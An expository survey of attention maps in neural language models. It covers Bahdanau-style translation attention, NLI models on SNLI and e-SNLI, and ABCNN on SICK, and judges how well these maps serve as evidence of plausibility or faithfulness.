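# Attention visualizations across language tasks and their reliability as evidence

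## What an attention map is and what it could be evidence of

Attention is a component of many neural networks for language. It computes a weighted average of vectors, usually one vector for each word of an input text, and passes that average on to the rest of the network. The weights lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and change from one step to the next. An attention map shows these weights as a grid, with the input words along one side, the output words (or the words of a second text) along the other, and each cell shaded according to its weight.

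Researchers publish attention maps to show what a model is doing. Some use them as evidence that the model has learned which words belong together. Others use them as evidence that certain words led to the model's answer, which is harder to establish.

### From scores to weights

The best-known early maps come from machine translation, where the usual network had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produced the translation from those vectors one word at a time. Both were recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item and update a vector, the hidden state, after each item. In the basic design, the encoder packed the whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck.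 They kept one hidden state for every source word and gave the decoder a different mixture of these states at each step.

Their encoder reads the sentence twice, from left to right and from right to left, and joins the two resulting states into a single vector $h_j$ for the source word at position $j$. The decoder has a hidden state of its own, $s$. Before output word number $i$ appears, a small scoring network compares the decoder's latest state with each $h_j$:

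$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

Training sets the numbers in $W$, $U$ and $v$ together with everything else in the model, with the sole aim of making correct translations more probable. Nobody shows the network which words correspond. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the weights give the average, $c_i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})} \qquad\qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

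Suppose a source sentence has three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three hidden states were the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the decoder would receive roughly (0.76, 0.33). Real states are much longer (2,000 numbers in the 2014 model), but the arithmetic is the same.

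Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same weights, since only the differences between scores matter. Each weight is therefore a relative share, and the weights at each step must add up to 1 across the source words, even when nothing in the source has much bearing on the next word.

On the full test set, Bahdanau and colleagues report a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human reference translations) of 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it, for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. This improvement is evidence that the averages are useful to the decoder, but it offers little guidance on how to interpret any single weight.

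### The English–French map

In the 2014 maps, the columns are English source words and the rows are French output words. Each row holds the weights for one French word, which add up to 1, though the weights in a column don't have to. Black stands for 0 and white for 1, but some other maps use darker cells for larger weights. The English word above the brightest cell in a row is the one with the largest weight for that French word.

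Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal because English and French largely share their word order. The famous exception is "European Economic Area", translated as "zone économique européenne". In the row for "zone", the bright cell is under "Area", two columns past the diagonal, and it moves back one column in each of the next two rows. The reversal is visible at a glance, which makes it easy to see why the picture persuaded people.

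In a subtler example, the model translated "the man" as "l' homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". A traditional alignment, which pairs words that translate one another, would join "l'" only to "the". Bahdanau and colleagues defend the spread of weight by arguing that the French article depends on the noun after it. But Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, points out that the same map ties "said" to punctuation as well as to the French "a dit", with nearly equal weights for "dit" and the full stop.

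Such pictures soon spread to other tasks. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reproduced the "European Economic Area" map and listed others from natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), summarization, machine translation post-editing, word inflection and matching users on social media. It described the quality of visualizations as difficult to evaluate, with evaluation "often limited to qualitative examples". For attention, it named only two exceptions, studies of conversation modelling and medical coding in which people rated the visualizations. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) still finds considerably fewer methods for evaluating attention maps than for drawing them.

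### Correspondence, plausibility and dependence

An author may print a map to show that two items correspond, as "zone" and "Area" do, or that people find the picture reasonable. The author may instead claim that the output depends on the marked items, so that a different source word in the bright column would have led to a different translation. Bahdanau and colleagues make all three claims about the same four maps. They write that the model aligned "zone" correctly, that the alignments agree with intuition, and that a row shows which source positions were "considered more important" for the output word.

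Each claim needs its own evidence. To test correspondence, one can compare the map with pairs marked by bilingual annotators, and Li reports that attention matches such pairs only in some cases. Testing reasonableness means asking people whether the map makes sense to them. Testing dependence requires an experiment that changes the input or the model and records the effect on the output. Many readers skip this experiment because the weights already seem to show what the output depends on. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) cautiously describes the usual reading, in which a weight is "presumably proportional to the word's relevance" to the decision.

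The usual terms for the last two claims are plausible and faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Reasoning process" is vague when applied to a network. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) give a definition for attention that can be checked, in which weights are faithful if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and that the interventions be of a kind that training has prepared the model for.

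An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They also argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. To show the harm an unfaithful explanation can do, they give the example of a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

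Any explanation simplifies, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch. They would therefore rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input than reject it over one counter-example. This bears on the debate over attention as explanation, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) partly by asking which of the two properties a reader wants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

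### A hidden state holds more than its own word

Each column is labeled with a word, but the weight multiplies a hidden state. In the 2014 model, each $h_j$ carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near position $j$. In the "l' homme" example, the state at "the" includes the right-to-left reading, which has just passed over "man", so the network could in principle choose the correct article from that state alone. Weight on "man" therefore does not prove that information about the noun arrived through that cell, and the information could have arrived even without that weight.

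If all the hidden states were identical, any set of attention weights would yield the same average, so the map could change completely without affecting the output. Recurrent networks can come close to this. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how closely the hidden states of a sentence align by averaging the cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states. A value of 1 means that they all point in the same direction. For LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, the values ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. The value was 0.69 on a collection of film reviews, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

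The same models put 28.6% of their attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens (words and punctuation marks). One explanation from Mohankumar and colleagues is that a state may summarize the whole context instead of its own word. If so, a bright cell under a full stop might reflect attention to a summary of the sentence, and a reader who thinks it shows attention to the full stop itself would dismiss it as noise.

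The problem also affects transformers, the networks built from stacked layers of attention that have largely replaced recurrent ones. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates that after a single layer, a position's own input token contributes a median of 30.6% to its vector. That token generally remains the largest single contributor, so the labels have some basis, but they become harder to defend deeper in the network. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that by the middle layers the vectors had drifted well away from the words they started as. When they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, the resulting maps still appeared linguistically structured, though this was judged by eye, as most favourable assessments of attention maps are.

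### Bypass paths

A bypass path is any path by which information reaches the output without passing through the weights in the picture. The 2014 model has several. It computes the probability of each French word from the average $c_i$, the decoder's hidden state and the previous French word. Only $c_i$ comes directly from the current row of the map. The decoder's state carries over information that earlier steps took from the source. Even its initial value depends on the entire English sentence, because the model computes it from the encoder's right-to-left state at the first word, after the encoder has processed all the others.

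In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) studied a German–English translation model as it produced the phrase "ladies and gentlemen". Once the model has produced "ladies and", it hardly needs the German to predict "gentlemen", and their measurements showed a strong influence from "ladies". The attention weights over the source still had to sum to one, and most of the weight went to the closing punctuation and the end-of-sentence mark. The vector that the network averages for that mark has almost zero length, so a large weight on it contributes almost nothing, even though it would be one of the brightest cells in its row of an attention map. Ferrando and Costa-jussà still regard such weights as informative because they regulate how much the source matters at that step, even when they are useless for finding the matching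 word.

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) divided the influence on each predicted word between the source sentence and the words already translated, in shares that add up to 1. In their English–French transformer, the source accounts for all of the influence on the first word. Its share falls as the translation grows, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence mark. In a map of attention to the source, a row near the bottom therefore describes a smaller part of what shaped the output than a row near the top, even though the weights in each row add up to 1 and both rows look equally authoritative.

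Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether changing a model's attention weights changes its output. They trained a recurrent German–English model with attention and altered the weights one output word at a time. In their opening example, the model still wrote "accessible" after they moved its attention from the corresponding German word, "verfügbar", to "alle" ("everyone"). Over the test data, they tried shuffling the weights, making them equal, and removing the largest. At least one of these alterations left the output unchanged for 68% of function words (such as "the" and "of"), 21% of content words, and 94% of end-of-sentence marks. The last figure fits the drop that Voita and colleagues measured in a different architecture.

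When every attention weight was set to zero, only 9% of function words survived, all of them commas, and no content words did. The bypass paths alone therefore could not preserve the other words, and those that survived the milder changes probably did so partly because of overlapping hidden states. However, the model had never received an all-zero average in training, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the collapse. The difference between word types seems more reliable, so a map of this kind is a better guide to where a noun came from than to where a function word such as "of" came from.

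### What to ask of a published map

Four questions largely settle what an attention map can support. The first is which quantity it shows, because a grid of raw scores looks much like a grid of weights, but its rows need not add up to 1. The second is how the examples were chosen. An example picked for its clarity shows that the model can produce such a pattern, but not how often it does. The third is which paths through the model bypass the weights, and the fourth is what tests anyone ran on the map itself, not just on the model's accuracy.

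The 2014 paper does fairly well on the first two. It plots softmax weights and gives their formula. It calls one of its four example sentences "arbitrary" and says the other three were randomly selected from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown vocabulary. That is more disclosure than a single hand-picked figure offers, but the selection leaves out the long sentences that motivated the design. Readers can find the bypass paths in the equations. The paper reports that the maps looked sensible on inspection, but it does not test whether altering a weight changes the French.

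## Natural language inference with recurrent networks

In translation, every row of an attention map belongs to a word that the model produced. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs only one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. For instance, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". Maps for this task usually pair words of the premise with words of the hypothesis. They don't include the label, so even a map that pairs the words perfectly doesn't show how the model gets from the pairs to the label.

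*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Neural networks first became competitive at the task with this corpus. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the three sentences were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Four other workers then labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the corpus. Counting the original label, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and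 all five for 58%.

### Attention once, or once per word

Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, started from a model without attention. One LSTM reads the premise and another reads the hypothesis. At each position, an LSTM has a hidden state, which is its output, and a cell state, which is its longer-term memory. The hypothesis LSTM starts with the premise LSTM's final cell state, so its memory already contains a summary of the premise when it reads its first word. The classifier receives only the last hidden state, $h_N$. This model labelled 80.9% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, against 77.6% for an earlier LSTM that encoded the two sentences separately.

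The simpler of their two attention designs computes one set of weights per sentence pair, after both LSTMs have finished. It scores the hidden state $h_i$ of each premise word against $h_N$, and the softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, as in the translation model:

$$e_i = w^\top \tanh(W^y h_i + W^h h_N) \qquad r = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The vector $r$ is the weighted average of the premise, and a last layer mixes it with $h_N$ before the choice of a label:

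$$h^* = \tanh(W^p r + W^x h_N)$$

Accuracy rose to 82.3%. A slightly larger network without attention, with about as many trained parameters, reached 81.4%, so size may account for some of the gain.

The other design, word-by-word attention, computes a new set of weights for every word of the hypothesis. For the word at position $t$, the score of premise word $i$ depends on the hidden state $h_t$ and on the result of the previous step:

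$$e_{ti} = w^\top \tanh(W^y h_i + W^h h_t + W^r r_{t-1}) \qquad r_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} h_i + \tanh(W^t r_{t-1})$$

The last layer is the same as before, with $r_N$ in place of $r$. This version reached 83.5%, the best published result on SNLI at the time. Letting attention run in both directions, from hypothesis to premise and back, made little difference (82.4% and 83.2% for the two designs).

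The classifier receives only $r_N$, the result for the last word of the hypothesis. The weights for an earlier word can affect the label only through the term $\tanh(W^t r_{t-1})$ in the formula for $r_t$, which carries each result into the next step, and through their influence on later weights. A map gives every hypothesis word the same space and the same scale of shading, so it does not show how much of an early word's contribution reached $r_N$.

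### Airplanes, trashcans and a rope

The maps for the single set of weights show which premise words received the most weight after the model had read the whole hypothesis. Rocktäschel and colleagues point to the weight on related words, such as "camel" where the other sentence has "animal", and on conflicting ones, such as "pink" against "blue". The premise in the colour example also mentions a yellow toy, but "yellow" received little weight, which they take as a sign of "contextual understanding". With longer premises, the weights spread almost evenly. They conclude that a single comparison with $h_N$ is limited when the label depends on several words.

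Word-by-word attention produced much sharper visualizations. It paired "airplane" with "aircraft", matched "garbage can" to the single word "trashcan", and linked "kids" to both "boy" and "girl". Some pairs required a little world knowledge, such as "snow" with "outside" and "mother" with "adult". When a hypothesis only reordered the words of its premise, the weights followed the new order. In one premise, the clause "which also has a rope leading out of it" was irrelevant to the hypothesis and received little weight.

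These examples are good evidence of correspondence, and they go beyond the translation maps because synonyms and category words are harder to match than a word and its usual translation. But the paper also draws conclusions about dependence. It describes the clause about the rope as "correctly neglected for determining entailment", and its abstract presents the maps as a demonstration of reasoning. Removing the clause and checking that the label stays the same would have tested the first claim directly. Rocktäschel (2017) described the same maps more carefully in his doctoral thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, where "contextual understanding" became "sensitivity to context" and "reasoning" over pairs of words became "comparison".

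The choice of examples is fairly well documented. For each model, Rocktäschel and colleagues drew ten random pairs from the validation data and hand-picked which attention maps to print, four for single attention and seven for word-by-word attention. Printing seven out of ten is only mildly selective, and one of the seven shows a failure, in which the sentences are unrelated and the weight falls on function words. Ten pairs are too few to estimate how common successes or failures are in a validation set of 10,000.

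### The last hidden state as a bypass path

Rocktäschel and colleagues warn that interpretations based on attention weights "have to be taken with care", because nothing forces the model to rely only on the attended premise. The term $W^x h_N$ in the last layer passes the last hidden state directly to the classifier, bypassing the attention weights. They suspect that $h_N$ dominates the decision when the two sentences are unrelated. If so, the attention map in those cases shows a component that has little effect on the decision.

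This bypass path can carry information about both sentences, because the hypothesis LSTM starts from the premise's final cell state. The model without attention reached 80.9% accuracy using $h_N$ alone, and adding word-by-word attention raised that by 2.6 percentage points. The 80.9% shows how much the path can carry when the model is trained without attention. A model trained with attention may well use the path less, and Rocktäschel and colleagues argue that its cell state no longer has to store the whole premise. They did not measure how much the trained model relies on $r$ and how much on $h_N$, which they could have estimated by removing one or the other.

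### Three labels from nearly the same map

In another network, ESIM, the attention map was almost independent of the label. ESIM is a strong SNLI model that encodes both sentences with LSTMs, pairs their words by attention and then runs a further LSTM over the paired words. In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) combined the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses: the kid is taking a nap in the garden, she is having fun there with her family, and she is having fun there. ESIM correctly labeled these contradiction, neutral and entailment, but its three attention maps looked much alike.

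ESIM's attention scores measure the similarity of two hidden states, and later layers determine whether similar words agree or conflict. Attention can therefore link "playing" with "taking a nap" because they occupy corresponding places in their sentences, whether or not a child can do both at once.

To see which pairs affected the label, Ghaeini and colleagues computed $|\partial S(y)/\partial e_{ij}|$, which measures how strongly the chosen label's score responds to a tiny change in each cell $e_{ij}$ of the map. These saliency maps did differ, with "is playing" and "taking a nap" standing out for the contradiction and "kid" and "her family" for the neutral pair. They also compared a small and a large ESIM on the hypothesis "A man ordered a book", using premises in which either John or Mary ordered the book. Only the large model drew the right conclusion from the names. Its attention map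 resembled the small model's, but its saliency was concentrated on the cells that joined each name to "man".

The evidence consists of a handful of sentences, some apparently written for the purpose, and a derivative describes only very small changes. But more examples would not fix the attention maps' failure here, because if the same map can accompany three different answers, it cannot explain any of them.

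### Labels without a premise

The data gave a simpler reason to doubt premise maps, because a model can often predict the label without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary text classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% on SNLI with an LSTM encoder that saw only the hypotheses. Their hypothesis-only approach did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten inference datasets they tried.

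The clues came from how workers wrote their sentences. To contradict a caption, many added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, since sleeping rules out most activities. For a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "instrument". Neutral sentences tended to be longer and add a purpose or detail. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the example in the instructions, where dogs became "animals outdoors" and puppies ran "to catch a stick".

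In one of their SNLI examples, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock, and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". An attention map could look sensible, pairing "woman" with "woman" and "sticks" with "sticks", even if the label came from the word "not". Because the weights over the premise must add up to 1, the map would not show that the premise had played no part. In Rocktäschel and colleagues' models, "not" could easily influence the label through $h_N$, the state of the LSTM that has just read the hypothesis.

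To test whether models take this shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had not. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. They attributed the gap to heavy reliance on clues in the hypothesis, though hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. Clues of the kind their classifier had learned point to the wrong label in all of the hard pairs, so ESIM must have used something else, most likely the premise, to label many of them correctly. A premise map may therefore be informative for some pairs and irrelevant for others, and one cannot tell which from the map alone.

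*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had its highest average confidence, 0.84, on contradictions, and its strongest clues were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

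### Attention against human highlights

It is easier to test whether attention maps at least look reasonable to people on SNLI than on most datasets, because one version of SNLI includes human explanations. To create this version, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) showed workers each sentence pair with its correct label and asked them to highlight the words they considered essential to the label, then explain the label in a sentence. These explanations are much harder than the labels to produce from clues in the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, a network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations.

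The instructions influenced which words workers highlighted. Workers had to mark at least one premise word for entailment and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis, so there are no human highlights to compare with an attention map over the premise. Camburu and colleagues also told workers to focus on what was not obvious and to skip words that appeared in both sentences.

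Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot used these highlights in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*. Their network encodes both sentences with the same bidirectional LSTM, and attention compares each word's hidden state with the final state of the other sentence. This resembles Rocktäschel and colleagues' single attention applied in both directions, and it has the same bypass path because the final states also go on towards the classifier. They evaluated the attention maps on the test set's roughly 3,000 entailment pairs, in which people had highlighted about 18% of the words.

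They also built a rule-based map as a second reference, without using a trained inference model. It ignores stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") and scores each remaining word by the sum of its similarities to the words of the other sentence, measured between fixed word vectors and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The map correlated moderately with the human highlights (0.52).

The researchers compared maps using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 when a map ranks every marked word above every unmarked one and 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance. With the heuristic as the reference, and words scoring at least 0.7 counted as marked, the human highlights had an AUC of 0.65 and the model's attention 0.56. At a cut-off of 0.5, the figures were 0.63 and 0.52. The human highlights had the higher AUC at 85% of the cut-offs tested. When maps were compared directly with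 the human highlights, the heuristic also matched them better than attention did. Much of the attention went to determiners, punctuation and other words that people skip. The researchers call raw attention weights "only loosely related to a plausible explanation".

Two features of the set-up limit what can be concluded from the scores. First, the heuristic rewards words that occur in both sentences, but the annotators were told to skip those words, so the two references conflict. Second, a low score isn't evidence that a map is unfaithful. As the study points out, if a model relies on the clues in SNLI, an accurate map of its workings should look odd to anyone who doesn't know about them.

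Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) reported a less favourable result for a similar LSTM network in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*. They counted a word as selected when its attention score passed a threshold and measured agreement with the highlights by F1, which combines the share of selected words that were highlighted with the share of highlighted words that were selected. They also ran LIME on the same network. LIME deletes words from the input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the changes. They also tried adding training terms that favour concentrated attention weights, without showing the network any highlights.

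| Method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention with the extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| LIME on the plain attention network | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Selecting every word | about 31 | about 52 |

The last row is calculated from the share of highlighted words, which Thorne and colleagues report as 18.5% in premises and 35.2% in hypotheses. Plain attention did worse than marking the entire sentence. LIME's score on the premise is more informative because LIME works by changing the input. The label evidently depended on many of the premise words that people highlight, but the attention weights failed to pick them out. LIME took 64 seconds per sentence pair, while attention took a hundredth of a second.

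Attention weights in large language models do not clearly match human highlights any better. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared attention weights with e-SNLI highlights and found an F1 of 28.7 for Llama-3-8B, against 26.5 for randomly chosen words. Mistral-7B scored higher, at 36.3. Further training on the task did not change Llama's attention score, but it raised the score of a gradient-based method from 44.6 to 49.2.

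### Training attention to look reasonable

When raw attention weights differ from human highlights, training can bring them closer. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained LSTM models with a second goal, using a factor $\lambda$ to set its importance relative to predicting the correct labels. They tried three such goals: weights concentrated on few words, weights close to a heuristic map, and scores close to the human highlights.

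All three methods could make the maps more plausible on e-SNLI, but two of them could also lower performance. Concentration was easy to overdo. At $\lambda = 0.06$, the F-score for the labels fell from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in a pair about children on a rug, the only words still highlighted were "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis. Training on human highlights also lowered performance somewhat, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the peculiar annotation rules. The heuristic did not lower performance. Stacking more LSTM layers made plausible maps harder to get whatever the training goal, probably because deeper hidden states are less closely tied to the words at their positions.

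They did not measure faithfulness, which is a concern because a model with a bypass path can satisfy the new goal by moving its attention weights to the words people like while still choosing labels as before. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about this situation, where the map improves without any change in the decision.

Mohankumar and colleagues instead changed how the network learns its hidden states, without using human highlights. During training, they penalized the network when the states of a sentence pointed in similar directions, so that moving weight from one word to another would change the weighted average. Shuffling the attention weights then affected the predictions more, and people preferred the new maps to the ordinary ones in 62.2% of SNLI samples, the smallest margin among the four datasets where people compared them. The results are still some evidence that changing the hidden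 states can make attention both more plausible and more faithful.

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) provides indirect evidence that training a model's attention changes its decisions. Stacey and colleagues trained some of the attention in the last layer of BERT, a transformer, to follow the e-SNLI explanations. Before this training, the premise (with the marker that follows it) received 22.9% of the attention they examined. After they trained all the heads in that layer, it received 50.9%. Their best version, with three trained heads, raised accuracy on SNLI from 89.77% to 90.17%, and on the hard pairs from 79.36% to 80.15%. When they shuffled the target weights, accuracy fell slightly below the starting point, so the content of the explanations mattered. The gains are small, but they are larger on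 the hard pairs, where the premise is most needed, which suggests that the new attention affected the model's decisions.

Few studies measure both plausibility and faithfulness, and they disagree. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) found that training attention on human-marked words also brought it closer to the words that drove the model's output, but for sentiment analysis rather than inference. *REFER* (2023) trained a model to extract highlights from e-SNLI that were both plausible and faithful. Plausibility improved with human annotation, and using half of the available highlights matched the result of using all of them. Faithfulness had no clear relationship to the number of human highlights.

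## Phrase similarity matrices for textual entailment

In *ABCNN*, another early model for textual entailment, Yin, Schütze and colleagues (2015) compared two sentences with convolutional networks. They printed what they called attention matrices, which are tables of how close the vectors of one sentence lie to the vectors of the other. Unlike Rocktäschel and colleagues' networks, the model doesn't learn how to score pairs of words or use a softmax to turn the scores into weights.

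A convolutional network moves a window, here three words wide, along the sentence and computes one vector from the words in each window, using the same trained weights at every position. An LSTM's hidden state may carry traces of the whole sentence, but a vector from the first convolution depends on at most three words, so its label in an attention map is more accurate. Windows can extend past either end of the sentence, with zeros filling the empty positions. The word vectors come from word2vec, which learns them from the contexts in which words occur in a large collection of text, and Yin and colleagues kept them fixed during training.

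### From distances to weights

To fill the matrix, the network takes each vector $x_i$ from the first sentence and each vector $y_j$ from the second and measures the distance between them:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert}$$

Identical vectors score 1, vectors at distance 1 score 0.5, and vectors at distance 3 score 0.25. The formula has no trained parameters, although above the word level the vectors it compares come from trained convolutions. Rows don't have to add up to 1, so a word without a counterpart can have low scores across its whole row, which softmax weights can't show.

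The network has three versions. ABCNN-2 adds up each row to get one weight for each phrase of the first sentence, and each column to do the same for the second. It then multiplies every phrase vector by its weight and sums the results over windows of three neighbouring phrases, a step known as pooling:

$$a_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \qquad\qquad p_j = \sum_{k=j}^{j+2} a_k x_k$$

The sums discard the pairings that a reader sees in the grid. Suppose the second sentence has three phrases. A phrase that is identical to one of them and at distance 3 from the other two gets a weight of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A phrase at distance 1 from all three also gets 1.5, so pooling treats the two phrases alike even though only the first has an exact counterpart.

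ABCNN-1 instead uses the matrix before the convolution. It gives each word a second vector, $\sum_j A_{ij} w_j$, where $w_j$ is a trained vector for position $j$ in the other sentence. The convolution takes both this vector and the ordinary word vector as input. Individual cells of the matrix can matter here, though $w_j$ depends on the position, not on the word there. ABCNN-3 combines both methods.

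For entailment, the matrix affects the label only indirectly. At each level, the network condenses each sentence into one vector, then computes the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between the two vectors. Two convolutions give three levels, counting the words, and so six numbers. A second copy of the network processes the same sentences with all shared words removed and supplies six more. The final classifier receives these twelve numbers and 24 hand-made features, such as whether either sentence contains "not". On a paraphrase task, Yin and colleagues also passed a condensed form of the matrix to the classifier, but they describe no such step for entailment.

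### One pair at three levels

Yin and colleagues tested entailment on SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 English sentence pairs. Its makers started from captions of photos and videos and rewrote each one to keep its meaning, to contradict it, or to reuse most of its words with a different meaning (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, 2014). Ten people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

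The figure shows ABCNN-2's matrices for one sentence pair, "People are walking outside the building that has several murals on it" and "Several people are in front of a colorful building". The pair is number 164 in the dataset's training file, *SICK train*, and is labeled entailment. Yin and colleagues do not explain why they chose it or report which label the network gave it.

The top grid compares single words, with darker blue for higher scores. Words with an equivalent in the other sentence score high, while "walking", "murals", "front" and "colorful" score low. Yin and colleagues rightly find this pattern reasonable, but the network did not learn it from SICK. The word vectors were fixed and the scoring formula has no trainable parameters, so an untrained ABCNN-2 would produce the same grid. The published equations also apply the weights only to the output of a convolution, so as written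 they do not use the word-level grid in pooling.

The middle grid compares three-word phrases after the first convolution. "The building that" matches "a colorful building", and both "are walking outside" and "walking outside the" match "are in front". The last two matches are more impressive because the phrases share little beyond "are". The row and column sums, drawn along the edges, are highest for "people are walking outside the building that" in the first sentence and for "several people are in" and "of a colorful building" in the second.

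The bottom grid, after the second convolution, is smoother. Yin and colleagues label its rows and columns as five-word phrases and point out that "several murals on it" matches "of a colorful building", a match they consider crucial to the decision. These labels are slightly too narrow because pooling between the two convolutions also mixes neighbouring columns, so each vector can draw on up to seven words.

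### "It" and "building"

In the bottom right corner of the middle grid, "on it" and "it" both match "building". Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the network detects coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing.

The network's construction rules out this reading at that level. The vector for the final "it" comes from a window that contains only "it" and two empty places. ABCNN-2 computes this vector before any attention, so the vector would be the same whether the murals were on a bus or a bridge. It therefore can't carry information about what "it" refers to.

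A simpler explanation is that the two vectors are close because their windows are nearly empty. The last window of the second sentence also holds one word, "building", and two empty places. The two windows are identical in two places out of three, whereas most other pairs differ in all three. Shared zeros in the empty places would also help explain the high scores that Yin and colleagues report at both ends of the bottom grid's main diagonal, where windows extend past the sentences. They read those scores as matches between the opening phrases and between the closing ones. They don't report testing whether the match with "it" depended on the pronoun or on the end of the sentence, which they could have done by adding a word after "it" or ending the sentence with an unrelated noun.

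### How much the matrix adds

The accuracies on SICK's 4,906 test pairs put an approximate limit on what the matrix contributes:

| Model | One convolution | Two convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ABCNN-1 | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| ABCNN-2 | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| ABCNN-3 | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| ABCNN-3 without the 24 features | not reported | 84.6% |

With two convolutions, ABCNN-2 scores 0.8 percentage points higher than the network without attention, a difference of about 39 test pairs. ABCNN-3 scores 1.2 points higher. Removing the hand-made features from ABCNN-3 lowers its score by 1.6 points, more than attention adds. Yin and colleagues tested for significance against the best earlier system, which scored 84.6%, but not against their own network without attention.

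The noise in the labels is also larger than these differences. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a partial recheck of SICK that changed 409 of 3,016 labels, including 196 in the test set, or 4% of all test pairs. However, wrong labels affect every model in the table and don't necessarily favour any of them.

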